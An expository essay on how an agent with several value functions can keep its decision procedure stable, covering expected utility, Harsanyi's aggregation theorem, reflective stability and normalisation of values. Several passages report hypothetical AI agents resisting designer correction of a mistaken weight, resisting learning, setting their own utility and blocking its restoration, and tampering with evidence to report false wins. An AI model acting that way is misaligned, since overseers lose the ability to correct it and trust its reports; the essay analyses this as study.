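# How an agent with several value systems can keep its decision procedure stable

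## What it means to hold several values and to approve of one's own procedure

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should follow from its beliefs and values. Most of the theory starts from a single ranking of outcomes, but many agents don't have one. A parent may care about both her children and her work. A public body may answer to several groups of people, and someone unsure about ethics may give some credence to each of two conflicting moral theories. Such an agent needs a rule for combining its values before it can act. If it can also rewrite itself, or build other agents to act after it, it can choose the rule too. It may then use its current rule to judge its own way of deciding, and find that it would do better to decide some other way. A procedure is stable if an agent that judges it by its own rule finds no reason to replace it.

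Suppose an agent manages a road through a forest and can close it, leave it open or charge a toll. The agent has two value functions, each of which assigns numbers to outcomes according to how good they are by one standard.

| Option | Wildlife | People |
|---|---|---|
| Close the road | 10 | 0 |
| Open it | 0 | 8 |
| Charge a toll | 6 | 5 |

Closing is best for wildlife, opening is best for people, and the toll comes second on both. The agent cannot rule out any of the three, because switching from one to another always raises one score and lowers the other (economists call such options Pareto-optimal). An agent that adds the scores will charge the toll, which totals 11 against 10 for closing and 8 for opening. If it counts wildlife twice, it will close the road, which totals 20 against 17 for the toll and 8 for opening. The scores don't determine which sum to use, or whether to use a sum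 at all. Whatever rule the agent adopts, the overall ranking it produces is the agent's aggregate.

### What the numbers mean

If the scores only ranked outcomes from worse to better, an agent could not use them to weigh risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two coin tosses. A toss between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a toss between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but the second toss now averages 5 and so has the higher average.

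To get numbers that can meaningfully be averaged, Frank Ramsey and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern looked at choices between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam might be indifferent between a sure holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok is then worth 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. On this reading, the 6 in the wildlife column means that, by the wildlife standard alone, the toll is as good as a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of closing the road and a 40 per cent chance of opening it.

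The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed when an agent's preferences fit this formula. They need four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent holds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
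- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a mixture of B with any C is at least as good as a mixture of A with that same C in the same proportion.

Preferences obey all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected u. Any function u′ = au + b, with a positive, represents the same preferences equally well. For example, the holiday scale could run 1, 4, 5 instead of 0, 3/4, 1. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, so a total such as the toll's 11 has no meaning until something fixes the size of one column's unit relative to the other's.

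People have disputed most of the axioms. An agent probably doesn't have to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching sixty, and a later section covers what happens if it leaves such pairs unranked. Many people say they wouldn't accept any chance of death, however small, for ten dollars. That preference would violate continuity, but the same people will accept the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill.

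Independence is the axiom with the best-known counterexample, which comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw from 100 numbered tickets, most people would take $2,400 for certain over a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. If both options instead pay nothing on those 66 tickets, the choice is between a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and many people now prefer the chance of $2,500. Independence implies that the shared part should make no difference, so no utility function over the sums of money fits both choices. Some theorists respond by redescribing the outcomes, so that winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as worse than just winning nothing. Others give up the axiom.

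If an agent has several values, each of its value functions may obey the axioms while the aggregate does not. The next section presents John Harsanyi's theorem about what follows if the aggregate obeys them too.

### Goods, theories and people

The two columns of the road choice could, for example, stand for goods that a single agent cares about, such as otters in the river and short journeys for the villagers. The weight between them then depends on the agent's own preferences. The agent specifies it by saying how much extra travelling time it would accept for one more otter.

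The columns may also come from rival moral theories. For example, an agent might give 40 per cent credence to a theory on which ecosystems matter for their own sake and 60 per cent to one on which only people matter. The weights then come from the agent's credences, which are supposed to follow argument and evidence. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) recommends that the agent imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it, and do whatever that parliament would decide. The columns may instead belong to different people for whom the agent acts, such as an ecologist and a commuter, in which case the natural starting point is to count each person equally.

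Much the same mathematics applies to all of these. It combines a list of rankings or value functions into one overall ranking or choice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use this similarity in *Moral Uncertainty*. Their chapter *Ordinal Theories and the Social Choice Analogy* treats moral theories somewhat like voters and borrows from social choice theory, which studies how to get from individual preferences to a collective decision.

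Weighing moral theories is only partly like weighing the preferences of different people. A person whom the agent ignores has grounds for complaint, unlike a moral theory with 2 per cent credence. People can also misreport what they want in order to sway the result, which a theory has no motive to do. Even among people there is more than one problem, and *Aggregating Moral Preferences* distinguishes ranking outcomes morally by the well-being of those affected from designing a voting rule for an institution that lets voters make the decision.

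Comparing values is also easier on some readings of "several values" than on others. Someone who trades rank against salary can usually compare the two by looking at her own preferences, but preferences don't settle comparisons between two people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, you and I may have the same preferences over every lottery between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, even though Cardiff is a dream come true for me and the best of a bad lot for you.

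Moral theories may pose a worse problem, because some of them may only rank options. MacAskill had proposed to handle such theories with a weighted Borda count, in which an option earns points for its place in each theory's ranking and the agent multiplies those points by its credence in the theory. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that this method seems to implicitly turn rankings into quantities. The objection has force, because giving equal points for each step in a ranking assumes that the steps are equal in size, and a purely ordinal theory doesn't specify their size. Anyone who applies a theorem about voters to goods or theories therefore has to check that its premises still hold.

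### Approving of a successor

A successor is whichever agent acts later, either a newly built system or the same agent after some change. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that for an agent that is itself part of the world, there is no deep difference between building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals the same. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt and colleagues distinguish changes to the agent's policy, which alter its later actions directly, from changes to its utility function, which alter them by changing what it aims at. An agent with several value functions can also leave every function alone and rewrite the rule that combines them.

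An agent is reflectively consistent if its decision procedure can approve a successor that uses the same procedure. It is reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice, it will build only successors that are like it in that respect. Arbital's *Reflective stability* illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches some threshold.

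If a satisficer controls the road, adds the two scores and accepts any total of at least 10, it can either close the road, which scores 10, or charge the toll, which scores 11. It can approve a successor of the same design, which would do one or the other. But it can also approve a maximiser, which would charge the toll. The satisficer is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable, because it can approve its own procedure but may replace it the first time it builds a successor. A maximiser of the same total will build another maximiser if nothing else differs, because a satisficer might close the road and lose a point.

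Some decision procedures recommend their own replacement. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, does so in Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the box and a smaller sum lying beside it. A reliable predictor has already put a large sum in the box only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the smaller sum. A causal decision theorist takes both, because taking the smaller sum cannot change what is in the box, and so probably finds the box empty. If it could modify itself before the prediction, it would become an agent that leaves the smaller sum. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, regard a decision theory that recommends its own replacement as in some sense inconsistent.

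Many different sets of values can be reflectively stable, including bad ones. Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he foresees that he would then kill, which his current values oppose. By the same reasoning, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips would refuse a pill that would make it kind. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* argues that an AI that gets better at everything else may well correct a mistaken belief about gravity, but has no comparable reason to correct its utility function.

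The same goes for the weights in the road choice. The agent that adds the scores equally declines to become one that counts wildlife twice, because that successor would close the road, and by the equal sum closing is worth 10 and the toll 11. The agent that already counts wildlife twice also declines to switch to equal weights, because that successor would charge the toll, and with wildlife counted twice the toll is worth 17 and closing 20.

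All of this depends on the agent judging its future by the utility function it has when it decides. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proves for a formal model of such agents that they will not choose to modify their utility function, and notes that Schmidhuber and Omohundro had reached similar conclusions. An agent that instead judged each successor by the successor's own utility function could adopt one that gives every outcome a million points, and would then approve of any road policy.

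The argument also needs the world to cooperate. If a rich donor will restore a second forest on condition that the agent changes its weights, even a contented agent may take the deal. Demski and colleagues therefore assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. They say that one agent trusts another when it does not prefer to modify it, and that a set of properties "tiles" when the agent's earlier stages trust its later ones in this sense. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that picks its whole policy at once, by expected utility on its starting beliefs. For any policy that includes self-modification there is another with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. By assumption the two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. (It may still be indifferent, which falls short of reflective stability.)

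They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that makes only a single choice has no later decisions to trust. When the agent chooses its actions one at a time, they need much stronger assumptions. One is that the agent can value its own best future choice as accurately as if it knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) took an older approach, using agents that reason by logical proof. That approach is hindered by Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Proving that an agent will approve of its own procedure is therefore difficult even when the agent has only one utility function.

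### Failed plans and losing trades

An agent can have reason to change its procedure even when no exotic predictor is involved. Before he sails past the sirens, Ulysses would most like to hear them without being tied up and then go home. He foresees that the song will make him want to stay on the island for good, so he has the crew tie him to the mast, and he gets home, though with some humiliation. He lacks dynamic consistency, because a dynamically consistent agent later carries out the plan that it earlier judged best. The rope is a crude way to modify his successor. An agent that could edit itself would instead remove whatever was going to make it stay.

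A rule for ranking lotteries can make an agent's later choices conflict with its earlier ones even when its tastes stay fixed. The economist Peter Hammond argued that only an expected utility maximiser that also updates its beliefs in the standard way can be sure of following through on whatever plan it first judged best. He assumed that the agent predicts its later choices and plans around them. Edward McClennen and others reject this assumption and recommend resolute choice, which means sticking to the original plan. The usual reply is that an agent that acts against its present preference does not really have that preference. This reply seems weaker against an agent that can rewrite itself, since it can make its successor prefer to follow the plan, although its original procedure has then not lasted.

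A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own ranking. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic who cares about prestige and pay. She prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate one at $5,500, and the associate one to an assistant one at $6,000, because each time the extra prestige costs her only a little. But she prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays a lot more. The dean charges her $20 for each swap, and after three swaps she has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. She can be exploited because of the way she combines two ordinary values.

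If she knew what was coming, she could stop after one swap, so Gustafsson also gives a version in which she does know. The dean offers to let her keep the full professorship for good in return for a small fee. If she declines, he will offer the associate post, and if she declines that, the assistant post. She reasons backwards. She would accept the assistant post at the last offer, so at the offer before it she would take the associate post instead. Refusing the fee therefore means ending as an associate professor, which she likes less than a full professorship minus a small fee. She pays, although refusing all three offers would have left her with the same job and no fee.

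Gustafsson thinks that arguments of this kind succeed for completeness, transitivity and independence, and almost succeed for continuity. Defenders of resolute choice disagree. But an agent that expects to meet such a dean, and can change how it weighs prestige against pay, has a clear reason to make that change before the meeting. The agent with the road may be in a similar position without knowing it. If it could change how it combines its values, which ways of combining them would it keep?

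## Adding the values with fixed weights

The simplest way to combine value functions is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add the results. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that an agent has to combine them this way if it accepts three conditions. He was writing about a society and its members, but the theorem also holds for a single agent with value functions U₁ to Uₙ and an aggregate U.

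- Each value function ranks lotteries by their expected score.
- The aggregate also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.
- The aggregate respects unanimity. If one lottery has at least as high an expected score as another by every value function, the aggregate ranks it at least as high. If one of those scores is strictly higher, the aggregate ranks it strictly higher.

It follows that there are positive weights such that, up to a constant that makes no difference to any choice,

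U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, shows that the signs of the weights depend on the form of unanimity required. If the aggregate only has to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every value function is, it is still a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative, so the agent could count harm to wildlife as a gain. Requiring the aggregate to rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every value function does rules out negative weights, and the strict clause rules out zeros. The weights are unique, up to a common factor, if for each value function there is a pair of lotteries that it alone distinguishes. These results assume that the value functions and the aggregate use the same probabilities, an assumption that a later section drops.

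### Where the sum comes from

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs very little mathematics, and it carries over to the road. Suppose that any combination of scores is possible, and compare two tosses of a fair coin. One gives the toll's scores, (6, 5), on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The other gives (6, 0) on heads and (0, 5) on tails. Wildlife has an even chance of 6 or 0 either way, and people have an even chance of 5 or 0 either way. Unanimity therefore makes the aggregate indifferent between the tosses. Since the aggregate ranks lotteries by their average,

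½U(6, 5) + ½U(0, 0) = ½U(6, 0) + ½U(0, 5)

If U(0, 0) is set at zero, U(6, 5) equals U(6, 0) plus U(0, 5), so the toll's value is the sum of its contributions to wildlife and to people. Each contribution is also proportional to its score. A wildlife score of 6 is as good, by the wildlife standard, as a 60 per cent chance of a 10 and a 40 per cent chance of a 0. If people's score stays at 0 throughout, the two options must also have equal aggregate value. U(6, 0) is therefore 0.6 times U(10, 0), and the weight on each wildlife point is a tenth of U(10, 0).

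Harsanyi tacitly assumed in his proof that the scores could be freely recombined in this way, but the theorem doesn't need that assumption. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) proves it with a separating hyperplane, a flat surface that keeps two sets of points apart.

With two values, each lottery is a point on a graph, with its expected wildlife score on the horizontal axis and its expected score for people on the vertical axis. The three road options are the corners of a triangle, and the lotteries over them fill it. Unanimity means that the aggregate depends only on where a point lies. Expected utility means that the aggregate's value at the midpoint between two points is the average of its values at those points. Points that the aggregate ranks equally must therefore lie on straight parallel lines, which slope downwards because both scores count in favour.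 The agent moves such a line up and to the right until it is about to leave the triangle, and chooses the last corner it touches.

The weights determine how much of one value the agent will give up to gain more of the other. If wildlife has weight w and people have weight 1 − w, closing the road scores 10w, opening it scores 8(1 − w), and the toll scores 5 + w. The agent opens the road if w is below 1/3, charges the toll if w is between 1/3 and 5/9, and closes the road if w is above 5/9.

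Other rules break one of the conditions. Suppose the agent multiplies the two scores to favour balance, and ranks lotteries by their average product. Closing and opening both have a product of 0, so a coin toss between them is also worth 0. A botched toll that scores only 1 on each standard has a product of 1. The agent would therefore choose the botched toll over the coin toss, even though the toss averages higher on both standards, with 5 for wildlife and 4 for people. Multiplying the averages instead makes the toss worth 20 and restores unanimity. But the toss is then worth more than either of its possible outcomes, which violates the independence axiom. A later section considers agents that accept this violation.

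*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the point to an AI meant to act on the merged preferences of many people. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want on reflection. If the aggregate includes a separate bonus for equality, the AI may make a choice that all of those people oppose. The essay concludes that the bonus must be dropped, because each person's own aversion to risk already accounts for what is good about equality. A commenter replied, fairly, that anyone who dislikes a theorem's conclusion can look for a premise to reject.

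*Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* considers a population of two in which it doesn't matter who gets which score, so (2, 0) is as good as (0, 2). A coin toss between them must then be as good as either. But the toss gives each person an expected score of 1, so by unanimity it is as good as (1, 1) for certain. An outcome in which one person has everything is therefore as good as an even split. Anyone who thinks the even split is better has to reject one of the steps or argue that the scores don't measure what they seem to.

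### What the sum measures

Amartya Sen and John Weymark both questioned what the scores mean, and *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) sets out their objections in detail. Sen pointed out that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities are built from preferences between gambles, and that nothing in their construction makes them measure how well off anyone is. He therefore thought Harsanyi had derived "only linearity", not utilitarianism, which tells us to add up welfare. Weymark added that the axioms concern only rankings. Someone could represent the same rankings by the squares of the scores, and the aggregate would then no longer be a sum of those new numbers.

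Suppose that closing the road gives wildlife 100 units of flourishing and the toll gives it 36. Suppose also that the wildlife standard is cautious about risk and scores outcomes by the square root of flourishing. The scores are then 10 and 6, as in the table, but an agent that adds them isn't adding flourishing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that adding such scores gives priority to the worse off, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. For example, if one person has ten units of welfare and another has none, their total is the same as if both had five, but the square roots add up to about 3.2 in the unequal case and 4.5 in the equal one. On their reading, the theorem still establishes the important result that the right attitude to inequality between people matches the right attitude to risk for one person.

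Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, thought that only a normative claim could connect these utilities with strength of preference, because logic doesn't connect them and the experimental evidence was mostly unfavourable. He and Fleurbaey later argued for the connection less directly. They imagine an observer who is already a utilitarian about outcomes that are certain, and who ranks them by adding up some independent measure of each person's welfare. They assume she can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that obeys expected utility and respects unanimity. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities must also represent her ranking. If outcomes are varied enough, both sums can represent the same ranking only if each person's utility is the welfare measure with a different zero and unit. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions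 must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin admit that the weights may be unequal, which classical utilitarians would not accept.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that such an extension exists. No such extension exists in the square-root example, because an observer who adds up flourishing cannot also defer to attitudes to risk that follow the square root of flourishing. Someone who thinks people may reasonably be cautious with their own welfare can therefore resist the reply. Fleurbaey and Mongin think the more serious objection is to deny that expected utility or unanimity is the right condition to impose on the aggregate.

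Sen also complained that the weights depend on the functions being added. If someone rescores wildlife out of 100 instead of 10, its weight must fall to a tenth to leave the ranking unchanged. Mongin responds by considering a rule that must work for every possible set of value functions and rank any two options using only their scores. Under conditions like Harsanyi's, the same weights then apply to every set of functions, and adding a symmetry condition makes those weights equal. But this rule would count wildlife ten times as heavily after the rescoring, so the scores must already share a meaningful scale before anyone applies it.

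This dispute matters more for whether a weighted sum is a good rule than for whether it is stable, because an agent can keep adding scores even if they don't measure welfare.

### Why the agent keeps its weights

Suppose the agent deciding about the road gives wildlife a weight of 0.45 and people a weight of 0.55. The toll then scores 5.45, closing the road scores 4.5 and opening it scores 4.4. Before it acts, the agent can hand the decision to a successor with different weights. It predicts what each possible successor would do and scores the result using its own current weights.

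| Successor's weight on wildlife | What it would do | Score by the present weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Open the road | 4.40 |
| 0.45 | Charge the toll | 5.45 |
| 0.50 | Charge the toll | 5.45 |
| 0.70 | Close the road | 4.50 |

The successor with a weight of 0.7 would score closing at 7 and the toll at 5.7, so it would close the road. The present agent scores closing at only 4.5, so it declines the change.

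The same reasoning works for any fixed weights. The present agent could do anything a successor would do, and it already picks the option that scores highest by its own weights, so no successor can do better by those weights than one that keeps them. This is true of each possible decision, so it is also true of their probability-weighted average when the agent doesn't know which decisions lie ahead.

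A successor with different weights might still do equally well. In the table, a weight of 0.5 leads to the same toll, so an agent that expects only this decision has no reason to prefer one weight to the other. It does have a reason if it may also have to choose between outcomes that score (10, 0) and (0, 9). These are worth 4.5 and 4.95 by its present weights, but 5 and 4.5 by equal weights, so a successor with equal weights would pick the wrong one. An agent that expects a wider range of decisions has reason to preserve its weights more exactly.

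The argument holds only if the agent predicts its successor's behaviour correctly and judges it by its current utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* shows what happens when either condition fails. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent in a model where, at each step, an agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step.

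A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then, as did the earlier agent that could give every outcome a million points. One example is a chess-playing program that discovers a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1 whatever happens. After doing so, it has no reason to win at chess, and its only remaining goal may be to stop anyone from changing the function back.

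An ignorant agent judges the future by its present function, but it predicts that it will keep acting as it does now, whatever it changes. If it were in charge of the road, it would score a switch to a weight of 0.7 at 5.45, because it would expect to charge the toll anyway. It is therefore indifferent between keeping its weights and changing them, so it might change them and close the road by accident.

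A realistic agent also judges by its present function, but it considers how the change would affect its later actions. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, it will keep acting optimally by its original function under every policy it later adopts. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy involves no self-modification. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, as long as its actions are no worse by the original function.

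The theorem covers only situations that the agent reaches, so it allows a successor that would act badly in circumstances that never arise. It also assumes that neither the agent's beliefs about the world nor its utilities depend on the modifications themselves. And it doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its evidence. The chess program would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened. *Preference stability* adds that a less capable agent may want to preserve its preferences but fail, because it cannot tell which changes to itself lead to which outcomes.

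This kind of stability also has drawbacks. If a designer meant to give wildlife a weight of 0.7 and typed 0.45 by mistake, the agent will oppose the correction for the same reason it declined the successor in the table. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent may resist further learning if learning would change its utility function. It may also remove a habit of exploring that its designers added, if exploring lowers its expected utility.

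### A theorem about choosing successors

The argument so far has been that an agent that maximises expected utility has a stable decision procedure. An online essay, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, proves the converse for a certain class of agents, which is that those with a stable decision procedure maximise expected utility.

In the essay, the retiring leader of an organisation has to choose a successor from a list of candidates. The successor then faces one of several scenarios, drawn at random with probabilities that don't depend on who was chosen. The successor picks an action, which leads to a lottery over a finite set of outcomes. Each scenario is therefore a numbered list of lotteries, one for each available action. The leader's choice has the same form, because averaging over the scenarios reduces each candidate to a lottery. The essay then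 imposes two axioms.

- Consequentialism: what the leader does, which may include choosing at random, depends only on the list of lotteries on offer.
- Reflective stability: call a candidate valid if in every scenario it would produce the same chances of each outcome as the leader would. Whenever a valid candidate is available, the leader's choice must produce the same overall chances as picking a valid one.

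The essay uses "consequentialist" in an unusual sense. In ethics, the word usually describes the view that an act is right because of how good its consequences are. By the essay's definition, an agent that always takes the first action on the list is a consequentialist, and so is one that assigns numbers to outcomes and aims for an average as close as possible to 12. An agent whose choice also depends on something else, such as a promise it made earlier, is not a consequentialist. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, had also argued for expected utility from a premise he called consequentialism, using decision trees that branch at the agent's choices and at chance events.

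Suppose the leader tosses a fair coin whenever it can either close or open the road, and there are two candidates, Ada and Ben. In one case, there are two equally likely scenarios, and the road can be closed or opened in both. Ada would toss a coin in both, as the leader would. Ben would toss a coin in one and open the road in the other. Overall, the road has a 50 per cent chance of closing under Ada and a 25 per cent chance under Ben, and Ada is the valid candidate.

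In a modified case, only one of the scenarios offers the choice, and in the other the road opens whatever the successor does. This time Ada would close the road if she had the choice, and Ben would toss a coin. Choosing Ada again gives a 50 per cent chance that the road closes, and choosing Ben gives a 25 per cent chance, but now Ben is the valid candidate. The leader faces the same two lotteries in both cases but would have to choose differently, which a consequentialist cannot do. The coin-tossing rule is therefore not reflectively stable.

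The rule fails because the leader passes up opposite shifts in probability. When it tosses the coin, it could instead have made closing more likely or less likely. The essay proves that a stable leader never passes up a shift in one scenario and the opposite shift in the same scenario or another. Each rejected shift can be drawn as an arrow from the lottery the leader chose to another it could have had. Any mixture of two such arrows is another such arrow, so the arrows form a convex set, meaning one that contains every point on a straight line between any two of its members. The reversed arrows form another convex set. For a stable leader the two sets don't overlap, so a hyperplane must separate them. This hyperplane is a line for the three outcomes of the road choice and would be a plane for four.

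The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, pointing away from the rejected shifts, gives each outcome a number. These numbers are the leader's utilities, and the leader always picks a lottery with the highest possible expected utility.

Some rejected shifts may lie exactly on the hyperplane, so two lotteries tie. The essay repeats the argument inside the hyperplane to get a second utility function, which the leader uses only to break ties in the first. If ties remain, there is a third, and so on, with the number of utility functions at most one fewer than the number of outcomes. The ordering is lexical, like that of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. This result is a little broader than von Neumann and Morgenstern's because it includes agents that break ties in this way, which violates the continuity axiom. The essay also proves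 the converse, that every agent of this kind is reflectively stable.

If the leader also respects unanimity, then by Harsanyi's theorem its main utility function is a weighted sum of its value functions. One of these value functions may have zero weight in that sum and be used only to break ties. For example, an agent might put wildlife first and consider people's interests only when its options are equally good for wildlife.

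How much this shows depends on the axioms. The scenario must not depend on who the successor is, which excludes predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem. The proof also assumes that any action can lead to any lottery. An agent that values some acts for their own sake could count those acts as part of the outcome. But then keeping a promise could never lead to an outcome in which the agent had broken it, so some of the scenarios used in the proof would be impossible.

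The coin-tossing leader could also object that if it wants the road to have an even chance of closing, Ada really is the better appointment in the second case, because she makes up for the scenario in which the road opens regardless. The leader would then depart from its own rule for a reason that comes from the rule. That makes the rule unstable, as the essay claims, but it doesn't show that wanting an even chance is a mistake.

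### Stability does not choose the weights

Agents with weights of 0.45 and 0.7 would each refuse to adopt the other's weight, as the agents with equal and doubled weights did earlier. They could agree about every fact and every score in the table and pass the same stability tests, yet always manage the road differently. An agent's finding that it would keep a weight of 0.45 is therefore no evidence that the weight is right.

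Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights either. In the proof, the weight on wildlife came from U(10, 0), the aggregate's value for an outcome that is excellent for wildlife and bad for people, so the agent must already have decided how much that outcome is worth. The succession theorem doesn't help. It gives each agent a direction in the space of lotteries, but according to the essay, comparing or combining two agents' utilities requires a further argument for putting them on a common scale.

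### Does the agent still have several values?

An agent that adds its values with fixed weights acts on a single utility function, so arguably it no longer has several values. The agent in the road example could record the totals 4.5, 4.4 and 5.45 and erase both columns. A successor with only the totals would make the same choice from any lotteries over the three options. If no other decisions lie ahead, the present agent has no objection to such a successor, because stability only requires it to preserve the ranking.

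A discussion beneath *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* gives another reason. One agent wants at least 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants the same for staples. If they fight, each has a 30 per cent chance of winning. An AI that acted for both and left neither worse off than a fight would have to prefer a fair coin toss between the two outcomes to either of them for certain. No expected utility maximiser can prefer a toss to both of its possible results. One suggestion was to toss the coin first and then build an AI that maximises whichever value wins. The reply was that such an AI would not embody what the two agents jointly wanted, because the toss would already have settled their conflict and the AI would pursue one value and ignore the other.

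Each value with a positive weight still affects what the agent does. If opening the road were worth 10 to people instead of 8, the agent with a weight of 0.45 would score it at 5.5 and open the road. The columns also let the agent handle cases that the totals don't cover. If someone proposes a tunnel for otters, the agent can score it for wildlife and for people, then add the weighted scores. If it learns that the toll helps the otters less than it had thought, it can correct the wildlife score and leave the other unchanged. A list of totals for every possible outcome would serve the same purpose, but no real agent has such a list, and it would need something like the columns to make one.

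The second answer seems right if having several values just means that more than one thing matters. But people often mean more than this, for example that each value should get a reasonable share, or that some conflicts have no correct resolution. A fixed sum allows for neither, and an agent that judges its successors by that sum has no reason to build a successor that allows for either.

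## Putting different values on one scale

Because the unit of each value function is arbitrary, an agent that weights the functions equally can make different choices depending on the units. If it adds the original scores in the road choice, it charges the toll. If every score in the people column is first multiplied by ten, the totals are 10 for closing the road, 56 for charging the toll and 80 for opening the road, so the agent opens the road.

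The agent's choice depends on how many wildlife points one point for people is worth, which works like an exchange rate. On the original scores, the earlier weight thresholds correspond to rates of 0.8 and 2. The agent closes the road if the rate is below 0.8, charges the toll if it is between 0.8 and 2, and opens the road if it is above 2.

An agent that is unsure about ethics can easily set an extreme exchange rate between theories without noticing. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) consider someone torn between total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the average. She might assume that the theories agree about how much is at stake in a world with one person. But in a world of billions, where she makes her real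 decisions, the total can change by billions of times as much as the average. She would therefore nearly always do what total utilitarianism recommends, even if she thought it much less likely to be true. If she instead assumed that the theories agree about a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, she would nearly always follow average utilitarianism.

### Equalising the spread

A normalisation is a rule for putting value functions with different units on one scale. The rules in this section divide each function by some measure of how spread out its scores are. If s(U₁) is the spread of U₁, the aggregate is

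U = w₁U₁/s(U₁) + w₂U₂/s(U₂) + … + wₙUₙ/s(Uₙ)

Multiplying the people scores by ten also multiplies their spread by ten, so dividing by the spread cancels the change. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) compares normalising to giving every voter one vote. Without normalising, a sum favours whoever's utilities are on the largest scale.

The simplest measure of spread is the range, the best score minus the worst. Economists call equalising the ranges the zero-one rule, because every function can then run from 0 to 1. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed a version for moral theories. Amartya Sen had already objected that it would look just as fair to give the worst option 0 and make each function's scores add up to 1. With a fixed number of options, this amounts to equalising the distance from the worst score to the mean. Andrew Sepielli asked why one shouldn't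 equalise the distance from the mean to the best score instead. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added three more methods.

The table applies all six to the road with equal weights. It shows how many wildlife points one point for people is worth, first with the original three options and then with a motorway that scores (−20, 8).

| Spread | How to calculate it | Rate with three options | Rate with the motorway |
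|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best score minus worst | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Max-mean | Best score minus mean | 1.27 | 4.00 |
| Mean-min | Mean minus worst score | 1.23 | 3.62 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean | 1.25 | 3.53 |
| Deviation from the median | Average distance from the median | 1.25 | 3.27 |
| Mean difference | Average gap between two options | 1.25 | 3.56 |

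For example, the wildlife scores have a range of 10 and the people scores a range of 8, so a point for people is worth 10/8, or 1.25, wildlife points. Closing and opening then each total 1, and the toll totals 0.6 + 0.625 = 1.225. The toll ranks first under all six methods when there are three options.

### The case for equal variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues compare the methods using a principle of equal say, which holds that theories the agent finds equally likely should have equal influence over its decisions. They assume that each theory assigns a score to every possible option, that ratios between differences in a theory's scores are meaningful, and that the agent chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted average score.

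Some methods do badly in particular cases. One theory might rate nearly every option as about equally good and a few as terrible, while another rates nearly every option as about equally bad and a few as excellent. The two theories should presumably have equal influence, but max-mean favours the first and mean-min favours the second.

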